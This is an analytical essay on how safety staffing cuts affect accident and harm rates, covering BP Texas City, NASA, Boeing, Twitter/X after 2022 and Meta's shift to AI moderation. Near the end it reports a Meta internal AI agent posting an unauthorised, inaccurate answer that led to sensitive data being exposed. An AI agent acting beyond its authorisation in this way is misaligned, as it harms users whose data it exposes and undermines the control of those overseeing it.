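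The explosion came six years after the order to cut costs, a delay that fits Reason's account of latent failures. But the danger was recognized beforehand. In 2002 a study warned of a major accident, yet in late 2004 executives challenged the refinery to cut its budget by another 25 percent. By 2005 the refinery listed "Texas City kills someone" among its key risks.

### A falling injury rate before an explosion

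BP had reduced workplace injuries at Texas City by 70 percent, and a company spokesman said the lower rate had led BP to believe conditions were improving. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. In a passage Izundu quotes, it found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that it was controlling the risk of a major accident.

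Minor injuries and explosions have largely different causes. Handrails, gloves and careful habits help prevent falls, cuts and burns. Preventing an explosion requires sound pipes, working alarms and operators who know what to do when a unit's startup goes wrong. A refinery could improve the first set of precautions while neglecting the second. A drop in minor incidents therefore suggests a lower risk of severe ones only if the same safeguards prevent both.

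Suppose a plant reduces its injuries from 50 a year to 15, while its yearly chance of an explosion rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Its injury rate falls by 70 percent, even if workers report every injury. Its chance of going five years without an explosion is still 95.1 percent, down from 99.5 percent, so the plant will probably look safe by either measure. But if an explosion would kill 15 people, expected deaths from explosions rise tenfold, from 0.015 to 0.15 a year.

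NASA also had a good record on worker safety but weak checks on shuttle work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that NASA's industrial safety programmes, which protected people at work, were "in good health". Employees at one shuttle depot had worked more than 750 days without an accident that made anyone miss work. But inspectors at Kennedy had formally rejected only 20 of 141,127 pieces of work in two and a half years, a rate of 0.014 percent that the Board called "statistically improbable". Managers had discouraged inspectors from rejecting work and told them to settle problems with the contractor, which left no record. The low rejection rate was therefore partly a result of weaker checking.

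### Fewer inspectors at Boeing

In 2019 Boeing planned to cut about 900 quality inspector jobs at its factories in Washington state. It argued that better tools and more reliable production had made many second checks unnecessary, and that mechanics could verify more of their own work. The machinists' union objected, and the company later restored many of the inspections. By January 2024 it said it had 20 percent more inspectors than in 2019.

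That month, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at the factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four retaining bolts. They made no record of the removal, so nobody inspected the panel afterward. The only member of the door team with experience removing such panels was on vacation. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight. More inspectors would not have helped if nobody told them there was something to inspect, which weakens any link between the accident and the planned job cuts.

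### The cuts that no inquiry examined

An inquiry can establish that a staffing decision contributed to one accident, but not how often such decisions contribute to accidents. Suppose that 90% of refineries cut their budgets in the 1990s. Even if the cuts had no effect on safety, about 90% of later explosions would happen at refineries that had made them, and the inquiry into each of those explosions could truthfully describe a history of cost-cutting. To estimate how cuts affect the accident rate, researchers also need data on refineries that made cuts and had no accident, which accident inquiries don't cover.

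Hopkins (2000) argues in *Lessons from Longford* that Esso's failures, such as ignored warnings and deficient audits, were typical of large organisations. This makes his lessons widely useful, but it also implies that many other plants had the same failures without exploding.

NASA lost two space shuttles, too few to show whether the staff cuts of the 1990s changed the rate of loss. It lost Challenger on the 25th flight, before the cuts, and then completed 87 missions before it lost Columbia. The rate fell from 1 in 25 to 1 in 88 over a period when the workforce shrank by two-fifths, but NASA had also redesigned the faulty booster joint after Challenger.

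Hindsight distorts the evidence too, because investigators know which disaster happened and look for warnings that seem to match it. In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that removing duplicate checks on shuttle preparation was the biggest threat to crews since Challenger. The Board's findings about inspections at Kennedy suggest that he was worried about a different accident from the one that happened, even though his letter now seems to have predicted it.

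As well as failures, the Board studied organisations with good records. The US Navy had operated its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force rockets before launch, reported that 2.9 percent of those launches failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial ones. In both programmes, the people responsible for safety did not answer to those responsible for cost and schedule. The rockets and their payloads may also have differed, so independent checking may not explain all of the difference in failure rates.

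### Assessing a staffing change before making it

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, wants chemical plants to assess the danger of staffing changes as carefully as they routinely do before replacing a valve or altering a process. Its guidance draws partly on a 1992 fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, which killed five people during the cleaning of a vessel. After a reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked manager had organised the job.

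HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003) asks firms to assess a change in two ways. The first is mapping, in which the firm lists everyone the change affects and every task they perform, including emergency roles and paperwork, then checks that each task has a new owner with the skill and time to do it. Staff must take part, because they may be the only people who know about work that nobody has written down.

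The second is to test the new arrangement against realistic emergencies. At Texas City, that would have meant checking whether one board operator could manage a startup with a faulty gauge. HSE warns firms against staffing only for normal operation and against cutting jobs before the agreed precautions are in place. If they hire contractors, they should keep enough expertise to judge the contractors' work. They should also track warning signs such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, starting before the change so that they have a baseline.

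Other bodies have given similar advice. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* gives the removal of specialist staff from a site as an example of a large change. Esso made this change at Longford. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that American regulators require safety reviews of budget cuts and changes in staffing levels.

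There is little direct evidence that such assessments prevent accidents. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004) notes that HSE had seen some companies reduce staffing without considering the effects on safety, so there was a need for assessments. Rodriguez (2011), in *Impact of BP Baker Report*, asked safety staff and decision-makers in the chemical industry how the Baker Panel's report had affected their organisations. Their opinions can indicate whether firms changed their practices, but not whether fewer explosions followed. A convincing study would compare plants that adopted assessments at different times. It would measure leaks, overdue maintenance and failed alarms, because explosions are too rare for a useful comparison.

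NASA's experience suggests that an assessment can fail by being too optimistic, or by being right but making no difference. A NASA review in 1994 and 1995 judged that the shuttle programme could lose another 5,900 workers without compromising safety, and in 1996 an independent safety panel found that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. The assessment of October 2002 correctly identified the danger of moving Boeing's damage analysis to Houston, yet Columbia flew three months later with the transition plan unfinished. HSE's rule that precautions must come before cuts is meant to prevent this, but it works only if somebody has the authority to delay the change.

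## Twitter/X after the cuts of 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, began mass layoffs eight days later, and renamed the company X in 2023. The public record of its safety cuts is unusually full, largely because two governments had the legal power to ask about them. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, made X supply staffing numbers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already supervising how Twitter handled users' data, and it questioned former executives under oath. University researchers also counted hateful posts until X closed off most of their access to its data.

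### The staff who left

In June 2023 the Australian regulator, eSafety, asked X in a legal notice how many safety staff it had before and after the takeover. The table shows the main figures from its *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

| Staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety, worldwide (with contractors) | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety, Asia-Pacific (with contractors) | 111 | 61 | −45% |
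| Trust and safety engineers, worldwide | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators working as contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff, worldwide | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The 52 percent cut in directly employed moderators removed only 56 people. Contractors did nearly all the reviewing, and the total number of moderators fell by just 13 percent, from 2,720 to 2,356. The loss of 224 engineers was probably more serious, because they were most of the staff who could build and repair the tools that find harmful posts.

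X's worldwide trust and safety total may not include its moderators. If it does, the number of other staff in the total fell from 1,342 to 493, or 63 percent. But X listed 111 trust and safety staff in Asia-Pacific and, on a separate line, 2,053 moderators there, so at least the regional total must exclude most moderators.

Staffing can also change between two counts taken seven months apart. Twitter reportedly dropped most of its contractors in November 2022, yet it had only 12 percent fewer contract moderators in May 2023. Perhaps most of those contractors did other work, or perhaps Twitter had replaced some moderators by then.

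X supplied these numbers itself, and eSafety found that the company had not complied with the notice. Several answers were wrong, irrelevant or badly incomplete at the deadline, though X later filled some of the gaps. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate its cuts to a safety regulator.

Some of the weaknesses X admitted may be older than the cuts. Nobody at X worked solely on hateful conduct in May 2023 or before the takeover. X also had no software designed to spot "pile-ons", in which many accounts attack one person at once, and it did not block links to websites dedicated to harmful content. A regulator can reasonably object to these weaknesses, but they aren't evidence of what the layoffs did.

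### Slower replies to reports of hate

X also gave the regulator its median response times to users' reports of hateful conduct for the nine months before the takeover and the seven months after it.

| Reports about | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10 hours | 12 hours | +20% |
| Direct messages | 16 hours | 28 hours | +75% |

eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, the press release that accompanied the figures, describes people waiting "up to 28 hours" for a reply. But 28 hours was the median, so half of the people who reported a direct message waited at least that long.

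The median reply time covers reports that X rejected as well as those that led to a removal. X found no violation in more than 99 percent of the hateful-conduct reports it received from Australia, both before and after the takeover. If it rejected a similar share elsewhere, the median mostly reflects how long X took to reject a report. The time it took to deal with posts that did break the rules could have changed by more or less than the median did.

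Either fewer staff or more reports could have contributed to the delay. X received about 865,000 reports from Australia in the 277 days before the takeover and about 830,000 in the 216 days after it, so daily reports rose by 23 percent. If they rose as much in other countries, each remaining moderator had about 42 percent more reports to handle. The loss of moderators alone would have added 15 percent, so the growth in reports increased the workload more than the cuts did.

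Replies about posts slowed only modestly for such an increase in work. In the simple queue model, a team near its limit that took on 42 percent more work would have fallen further behind every day. X's moderators may have had spare capacity before the takeover, or may have spent less time on each report afterwards. Software may also have handled some of the reports.

Slow replies matter more for direct messages because X had no software to detect hate in them and relied entirely on user reports. From January 2022 to May 2023, it identified 18 hateful direct messages. We can infer almost nothing from that count about how many hateful messages people sent.

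### Security controls that nobody owned

Twitter had a poor record on data protection long before Musk arrived. In 2011 it settled FTC charges that it had misled users about how well it protected their information. In 2022 it paid $150 million over a new complaint that it had collected phone numbers and email addresses for security but also used them to target advertisements. It also agreed to run a full privacy and security programme, to assess the risks of every new product before launch, and to let an outside firm check its work.

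The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), a court filing on the FTC's behalf, uses sworn testimony from former Twitter executives and managers to describe what happened to that programme. Nearly half of the team responsible for security, governance, risk and compliance left. Within days of the first layoffs, the heads of privacy, information security and compliance resigned. They had been the last members of the committee that kept Twitter's data practices in line with the FTC's order.

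Lea Kissner, the former head of information security, testified that after the departures about half of the company's security controls had no designated owner. A control is a safeguard, such as a limit on which employees can open a database, and its owner makes sure it works. Damien Kieran, the former head of privacy, testified that nobody was responsible for about 37 percent of the privacy controls. In Reason's terms, each control without an owner was a latent failure. HSE's mapping exercise for chemical plants is meant to prevent such gaps.

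The accounting firm Ernst & Young, which Twitter had hired as its outside assessor, saw the same gaps. David Roque, a partner at the firm, testified that the departures "just left holes operationally". Its main contact at Twitter changed six times in two months. When Ernst & Young asked to begin work, Twitter replied that it didn't have the staff to help, and the firm resigned in February 2023. X later hired another assessor.

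These documents describe hazards and near misses more than actual harm. In December 2022 Musk reportedly told staff to give an outside journalist access to "everything at Twitter". Longtime security employees intervened, and the outsiders had to work through employees who accessed the systems for them. The FTC (2024) concluded in a letter to Congress that Musk's instructions would have violated its order if staff had carried them out. The episode is good evidence that safety staff can prevent harm, and also that enough of them remained a month after the layoffs to do so.

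That same month Musk ordered a move of servers from one data centre to another. Company policy was to wipe servers before they left a building, but employees had only days or weeks to move them and did not wipe them first. The testimony about the move describes a breach of this policy but no theft of data. It points to the rushed deadline as the cause, and a larger team might have done the same under that deadline.

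The testimony warrants some caution because the Justice Department was arguing a case and the former executives had left on bad terms, in protest, or at least in a hurry. Some controls might have lacked owners before the layoffs, particularly as the programme's deadline, 22 November 2022, fell in the middle of the departures. Twitter had also broken privacy law when it had far more staff, by misusing contact details from 2013 to 2019.

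X replied that the FTC had turned a routine check into a campaign against Musk. By X's count, the agency sent three demand letters in the five months before the takeover and 17 afterwards, with more than 200 demands. Roque gave X some support, testifying that the FTC seemed to be trying to influence his firm's findings before the work had started, and that it expected the assessment to find deficiencies. The *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, includes both sides' readings of his testimony.

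The judge denied X's request to end the settlement because X's duties came from the FTC's own order, which his court had no power to change. He did not rule on whose account was right. The FTC's investigation was still open three months later, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024). Even if the FTC had prejudged the assessment, the abandoned controls would still have had no owner. The same witness described both the pressure from the regulator and the gaps in the programme.

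### Child safety and outages

Claims that child safety on X collapsed, or that the site kept breaking down, are harder to support from primary documents. In February 2023 the Australian regulator, eSafety, asked X how it was dealing with child sexual exploitation. That September it issued X an infringement notice for A$610,500 for not answering properly. X did not pay and sought judicial review, and in December eSafety began its own proceedings. X also admitted that its answer about whether it detected live-streamed abuse was wrong because of "an inadvertent error", according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*.

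The loss of staff who knew the answers could well explain why X answered the regulator badly, which would be a small example of lost institutional knowledge. But a company can answer a regulator badly while its child-safety work continues as before, so the dispute doesn't show whether more children came to harm.

The U.S. Department of Justice mentions numerous news reports of outages, and Kissner testified that in November 2022 the remaining teams were struggling to keep the service running. This testimony is first-hand evidence of strain, but a claim about the outage rate would need a count of outages before and after the layoffs.

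### Counting hateful posts

The best-known evidence against X concerns hate speech. Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, took vocabulary from hate communities on the discussion site Reddit and narrowed it to 49 terms after three people had rated each word. They then searched Twitter for posts containing those terms in five random five-minute windows on each day of 2022.

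A slur can appear in a post that condemns it, so the researchers also ran each post through Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. They kept posts that scored above 0.7 for toxicity and dropped sexually explicit ones. To check whether people were posting more of everything, they collected a baseline of posts containing the word "thing". The baseline stayed fairly level after the takeover, while hateful posts rose sharply.

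The researchers also followed 195 people who had posted hateful messages in October or November 2022. The hateful share of their posts quadrupled immediately after the takeover. This probably exaggerates the change, because if more people posted hate in November than in October, the sample would include more people whose posts were most hateful in November.

In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) extended the count to 9 June 2023, when Musk's time as chief executive ended. They dropped one common insult about intelligence because people often used it without attacking any identity group. They read 100 of the posts that passed the filter and judged 91 clearly harmful. The table gives their weekly estimates, scaled up from the few minutes a day they sampled.

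| English-language posts per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| with a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| with a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| with a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Baseline posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

The ratio of hateful posts to baseline posts, which is close to an incident rate, rose by about 38 percent. The busiest week was in April 2023, when the beer brand Bud Light advertised with a transgender woman and many people posted abuse about it. Excluding that week, hateful posts rose by 44 percent and the ratio by about 33 percent.

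The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank whose figures eSafety quotes, also estimated that antisemitic posts in English rose, from 6,204 a week to 12,762. Hickey's team had too few antisemitic posts to analyse them separately, so the two studies cover largely different material, but both found an increase.

In the longer study, hate speech began to rise just before Musk completed the purchase, when Twitter still had all its moderators, which makes the rise harder to attribute to the layoffs. Hickey and colleagues suggest that people expected looser moderation, because Musk had promised it, and began testing the limits early. An American election less than two weeks after the takeover may have added to the abuse.

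Neither study includes a comparison platform. Tracking the same 49 terms on another large site over the same dates would have allowed a difference-in-differences estimate.

Some of the measured rise may also come from the way researchers collect old posts. A search of Twitter's archive would normally return only posts that are still up, and moderators had had more time to remove hateful posts from early 2022 than from November. But if moderators removed less after the takeover, more hate stayed up for users to read, which is a real harm. The studies can't separate what people wrote from what Twitter left online.

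### Bots and coordinated accounts

Musk had promised to defeat spam bots, so bot activity is a measure of how the company handled a problem its new management wanted to fix. The first study scored accounts with Botometer, which estimates whether an account is automated. Average scores rose after the takeover, including those for spammers and fake followers, but scores for accounts that fake grassroots political support fell.

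Hickey and colleagues thought the loss of the staff who removed bots was a likely explanation for the increases. But they calculated every score after the takeover, when Twitter had already banned some of the earlier bots, and banned accounts have no score. The average score could also have risen because real people left.

The longer study flagged groups of accounts as suspicious if they used the same three hashtags in the same order, reposted unusually similar material, or were active at the same times. None of these groups posted significantly more or less after the takeover. Bot scores rose among randomly chosen accounts but not significantly among the accounts behind randomly chosen posts, and each comparison used only 100 accounts from before the takeover and 100 from after. Musk evidently had not defeated the bots by June 2023, but the evidence that they had multiplied is weak.

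### Reinstated accounts, new rules and paid check marks

Twitter announced an amnesty for suspended accounts on 25 November 2022. By the end of May 2023 it had restored 6,103 accounts, 194 of which had been suspended for hateful conduct. eSafety takes these figures to be for Australia. Media reports put the worldwide total at about 62,000. If the same 3 percent applied everywhere, roughly 2,000 of the restored accounts had been suspended for hateful conduct. X says it assessed the risk of every account it restored, but it didn't monitor any of them more closely afterwards.

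The two thousand people whose accounts were restored could have written many hateful posts, and some had more than a million followers. The amnesty can't explain the first jump in hate speech, which came a month earlier, but it could explain part of why the level stayed high. It was also a policy decision that Twitter could have made without laying off any moderators.

Rule changes can also increase hateful posts independently of staff cuts. In April 2023 X deleted a passage in its hateful-conduct policy that protected transgender people. A moderator following the new policy might rightly leave up a post that the old one banned, so a full team would have made little difference to such posts. Transphobic posts rose much more than other kinds of hateful posts, but the Bud Light dispute happened in the same month, and the deletion can't explain any increase before April.

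Paid verification is a different kind of confounder. Selling check marks led to impersonation, which a count of slurs wouldn't measure. Kieran testified that Twitter skipped its normal security and privacy review so that the product team wouldn't have to slow down. Andrew Sayler, a former director of security engineering, testified that managers ignored some of his team's advice on preventing impersonation. The launch came five days after the first layoffs, and according to Kissner, Musk insisted on it although the teams were already overstretched. But managers had received the safety team's warnings before the layoffs and launched anyway.

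Selling check marks might also have spread hate if X gave subscribers more prominence or leniency. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that Twitter failed to act on 99 percent of the hateful posts by subscribers that it flagged. X told the regulator that it applied the same rules to subscribers and did not artificially amplify anyone. The group's figure is weaker evidence of leniency than it appears, because X also rejected more than 99 percent of ordinary Australian reports, both before and after the takeover.

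X's decision to close its data affected the measurements more than it affected the platform. The researchers lost access to the research feed during the longer study. Their baseline has no usable data for December 2022, and their 2023 sample covers five minutes a day, compared with 25 in the earlier sample. They discarded four-fifths of their 2022 data to make the two periods comparable. This left about 3,000 hateful posts over a year and a half, enough to detect a 50 percent rise but not to date it precisely or match it to particular layoffs.

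### X's defence

X's main reply to critics is that they should count views of hateful posts rather than the posts themselves, because a post that nobody reads does little harm. X argues that a platform can therefore leave more of these posts up and still protect its users by showing them to fewer people, a policy it calls "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". It told the Australian regulator that by July 2023 it had labelled more than 700,000 posts under its hateful-conduct policy and that labelled posts reached 81 percent fewer people than normal ones. Over a third of their authors then deleted the post, and only 4 percent appealed. X also cited the software company Sprinklr, which found that hateful posts got 67 percent fewer views each than posts that used slurs harmlessly.

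This argument has merit because views are a better measure of harm than posts, as the vandalism on Wikipedia illustrated, and software can limit a post's reach without waiting for a reviewer. X can also point out that it kept nearly nine-tenths of its moderators and upheld about the same share of Australian reports as before.

Whether the policy worked depends on what share of hateful posts X labelled. If hateful posts rose by 50 percent and each labelled one lost 81 percent of its audience, X would have had to label about 41 percent of all hateful posts to bring total views back to the old level, since 1.5 × (1 − 0.81 × 0.41) is roughly 1. The 700,000 figure can't show whether X reached that share without the total number of hateful posts. Sprinklr compared two kinds of post at one time, so its result doesn't settle the dispute, which is about change over time.

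Musk said in November 2022 that views of hate speech had fallen below their level before the takeover, and in December that they were still falling, but he did not explain how the company had measured them. Outsiders had no view counts from before the takeover, so Hickey and colleagues used likes as a substitute. In their 2023 data, posts with more likes tended to have more views (a correlation of 0.61). Weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70 percent, from 4,158 to 7,066. Likes per hateful post rose from 2.4 to 2.7, whereas successful suppression should have lowered them.

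The comparison with ordinary posts is less reliable. The study reports the growth in their weekly likes as both 4 percent and 24 percent, while its totals of 64.0 million and 84.6 million imply 32 percent. Likes on hateful posts grew faster on any of these figures, but the gap could be anywhere from 38 to 66 percentage points. The researchers also acknowledge that X may have introduced some of its measures too late to affect most of the period they studied. The data on likes for hateful posts are decent evidence against what Musk said in 2022, but much weaker evidence about how well the labels worked from mid-2023.

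### How much the staff cuts explain

The security controls that had no owner are the outcome most firmly tied to staffing. Executives who had run the programmes described the link first-hand, an outside auditor saw the same gaps, and no change in Twitter's rules or users could have caused them. The cuts probably also contributed to the slower replies, although the growth in reports may have mattered more. The impersonation that followed the sale of check marks came mainly from Twitter's decision to launch the sale against advice.

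The effect of the cuts is hardest to judge for hate speech, because the start of the rise and its persistence need separate explanations. The cuts didn't start the rise, but they may have prolonged it. A full team might have brought hate speech back down within weeks, as Twitter's staff presumably did after earlier surges, and losing 80 percent of the safety engineers would have made that harder. But the amnesty and the looser rules would also have kept hate speech high, and the available data fit all of these explanations about equally well.

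X could use its existing records to help separate the effect of the staff cuts from the effects of the amnesty and the new rules. It cut trust and safety staff by 45 percent in Asia-Pacific and 30 percent worldwide, while the amnesty and the new rules applied everywhere. If replies slowed more and hateful posts stayed up longer in the regions and languages that lost the most reviewers, staffing would be the most likely reason. If the regions changed by similar amounts, the rules and the restored accounts would look more important.

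No regulator has published such a comparison, and X has become less willing to answer questions. It went to a tribunal to challenge a later Australian notice about terrorism and violent extremism. When eSafety published other companies' answers in March 2025, it had none from X.

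## Meta and TikTok replace human reviewers with AI

Meta and TikTok are cutting reviewers, whereas X kept most of its moderators after 2022 but lost most of its safety engineers. Meta and TikTok both say AI can take over more of the reviewing. If they are right, users could see fewer harmful posts even as reviewers lose their jobs. The claim is hard to test at Meta because it also loosened its rules, laid off staff of every kind and moved thousands of people to other work, all within about 16 months.

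### Looser rules, then fewer people

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. It also focused its automated systems on illegal and severe material, and acted on milder violations only after a user reported them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts. Meta had therefore accepted some rise in harmful posts before its 2026 staff cuts.

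In March 2026, Meta announced that it would hand more enforcement to advanced AI "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the firms that had supplied moderators. Meta promised to deploy the new systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. People would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

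By June the timetable was much shorter. Hutchinson reported that Meta wanted AI to do 90 percent of the review work by the end of 2026. That target refers to review tasks, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten reviewers would lose their jobs, and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that it applies only to some types of content. The change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its reason is quality. The deadline may conflict with the promise made in March, because if a system is still doing worse than people by then, Meta will have to miss its target or lower its standard.

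Meta's general layoff came between those two dates, on 20 May. The company cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10 percent of its workforce, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles the same week, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026).

Meta executives had considered much deeper cuts. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes Project OT (Organisation Transformation), in which small groups of employees would supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent in two waves, in May and November. Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave a few hours before the May layoffs began.

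Meta told Reuters that the 60 percent cuts were only scenarios and always included the option of moving people to other jobs, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The company also said it had excluded several major units, but declined to say which units the scenarios covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta considered cuts that deep for its safety teams.

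Researchers inside Meta could compare incidents on teams that shrank in May with incidents on teams that would have shrunk in the cancelled November wave, if planning got far enough to name those teams. The Austrian study of layoff survivors compared firms in much the same way. The Meta comparison would be misleading if the company deliberately cut its safest teams first.

### What 13 percent fewer mistakes leaves out

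Meta's main evidence for the change is its own tests, in which the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. In March it had described much larger gains on particular tasks. Its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Companies naturally announce their best results, but if the software does that well on some tasks and makes only 13 percent fewer mistakes on average, it may be no better than people on others, and possibly worse.

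An average can also hide failures on rare, severe cases. Take an invented test of 10,000 posts:

| Type of post | Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,900 | 990 | 845 |
| Suicide or child abuse | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 995 | 865 |

Software could make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall but four times as many on the posts that matter most. Meta's real results may be very different, but the average alone can't rule this out. Meta could show whether this is happening by publishing the results for each type of harm.

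Somebody also has to decide which answers in a test are correct. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If similar decisions supplied the correct answers for the tests, a model could score well by copying reviewers' habits, including bad ones. It would have more trouble with new kinds of abuse because it would have no past decisions to copy. As reviewers leave, Meta will also have fewer new decisions to train its models on.

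The Decoder reports that Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The two models may make different mistakes, so good results from one are only weak evidence that the other moderates well.

A lower rate of mistakes does not guarantee fewer mistakes in total. If the 13 percent is a drop in mistakes per decision, the total would return to its old level once the software made about 15 percent more decisions than people had (1 / 0.87). Software can easily do that because human capacity no longer limits the number of decisions.

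Meta says users can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. But successful appeals are a poor measure of accuracy if users can't appeal properly, as at Facebook in 2020. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let people explain their appeals or attach evidence. Meta denied breaking the law. The finding predates the new systems, so it isn't evidence against them.

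### What employees describe

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI often fails to understand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up. Users also find it harder to get these mistakes corrected. Harrison Dupré recounts that one employee tried several times to contact certain teams about a problem, then discovered that Meta had disbanded them. If nobody else had taken over those teams' work, this would be the kind of gap HSE's mapping exercise is designed to find.

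Accounts differ on how much the teams shrank. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds, while Harrison Dupré writes that some still have half or two-thirds of their former staff. If the number of cases stayed the same, each remaining person would have three times as many after a two-thirds cut, but only one and a half times as many if two-thirds of the staff remained.

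Human reviewers should get fewer cases as software takes over, but the remaining ones may be harder. For example, a team with 80 easy cases that take one minute each and 20 hard cases that take five minutes each would have 180 minutes of work. If software took over 50 of the easy cases, the team would have half as many cases but still have 130 minutes of work. If Meta also halved the team, each person would have 44 percent more work. The increase would be smaller if the software also took on some difficult work, such as scams and drug sales, as Meta has said it will.

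Meta says its newer systems work in the languages of 98 percent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. This is consistent with what the employees say, because a system can operate in a language and still handle it badly. The 13 percent average wouldn't show the problem. If one language made up 2 percent of a test, doubling its mistakes would raise the overall rate of mistakes by only about 2 percent.

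Some outside evidence suggests that removals have increased. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a rise from about 18 a month to about 110. But the group counts only the cases it learns about, and more people may have contacted it as it became better known. Some of the removed accounts may also have broken Meta's rules.

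The employees' account is worth taking seriously because they see failures that don't appear in a test average. But unhappy employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a newspaper, so their account doesn't measure how common those failures are. It is stronger evidence about things they could observe directly, like missing teams, than about whether the AI makes more mistakes than the people it replaced.

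### How often users see harmful posts

Meta also publishes estimates of prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. It checks a sample of what people saw, so the estimates don't depend on anyone reporting the posts.

In early 2025, after the rule changes, bullying content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent, or about one extra view in every 10,000, according to TechRound. Violent and graphic material rose to roughly 0.09 percent. Meta attributed part of that rise to adjusting its filters to reduce wrongful removals, and reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Both trends fit the trade-off Zuckerberg described in January.

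These figures come from a year before the 2026 layoffs, so they can't measure the layoffs' effects. They provide a baseline and show that prevalence was already changing for other reasons.

Comparing later prevalence figures with earlier ones will require care, because prevalence includes only content that the current rules forbid. When Meta permits a kind of insult that it used to ban, measured prevalence falls even if people see just as many of those insults. If the AI that removes posts also labelled the sample of views, it would probably miss the same types of post that it had failed to remove. People who work separately from the enforcement system should label at least part of the sample, using one fixed set of rules.

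### More incidents, but also more code

Reuters obtained figures that come closer to an incident rate. Major technical and security incidents at Meta rose 40 percent from the previous year, and the time staff spent resolving them rose 70 percent. Over the same period, AI tools helped engineers produce far more code. Changes to internal platforms rose 220 percent, but changes that reached users rose only 36 percent.

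Whether Meta became less reliable depends on which of these serves as the measure of exposure.

| Measure of exposure | Growth in exposure | Change in incidents relative to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw count) | – | +40% |
| Code changes to internal platforms | +220% | −56% |
| Changes that reached users | +36% | +3% |

The incident rate hardly moved when measured against the changes that reach users, which probably affect them most. The ratios are rough because the incidents may have come from parts of the company that the code figures don't cover.

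The time spent per incident rose by about 21 percent (1.70 / 1.40), which a larger volume of code doesn't explain as easily. The incidents may have been more serious, or the people handling them may have known less about the systems. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, supports the second explanation. He spoke to teams that lost important knowledge when Meta moved their key engineers to labelling data for AI training. He also argues that a team needs at least six engineers to share emergency duty sensibly, whereas Project OT favoured teams of three to five.

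A comparison with the previous year can't separate the weeks before the May layoffs from the weeks after them. Meta could separate them using its own incident log, and could check whether incidents took longer to fix in the teams that lost the most engineers.

In March 2026, before the May layoffs, a Meta engineer used an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer without authorisation. Another employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours employees without permission could open systems that held sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder. Meta rated the event Sev 1, its second-highest level, and said that nobody had misused user data.

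The Australian Computer Society reports that the agent's information was inaccurate. It also quotes Meta's view that the exposure would not have happened had the engineer "known better, or did other checks". If Meta is right, experienced staff are the last safeguard against a bad answer from an agent, and losing such staff in May would have made a similar mistake more likely. That loss can't explain the March mistake, which came earlier.

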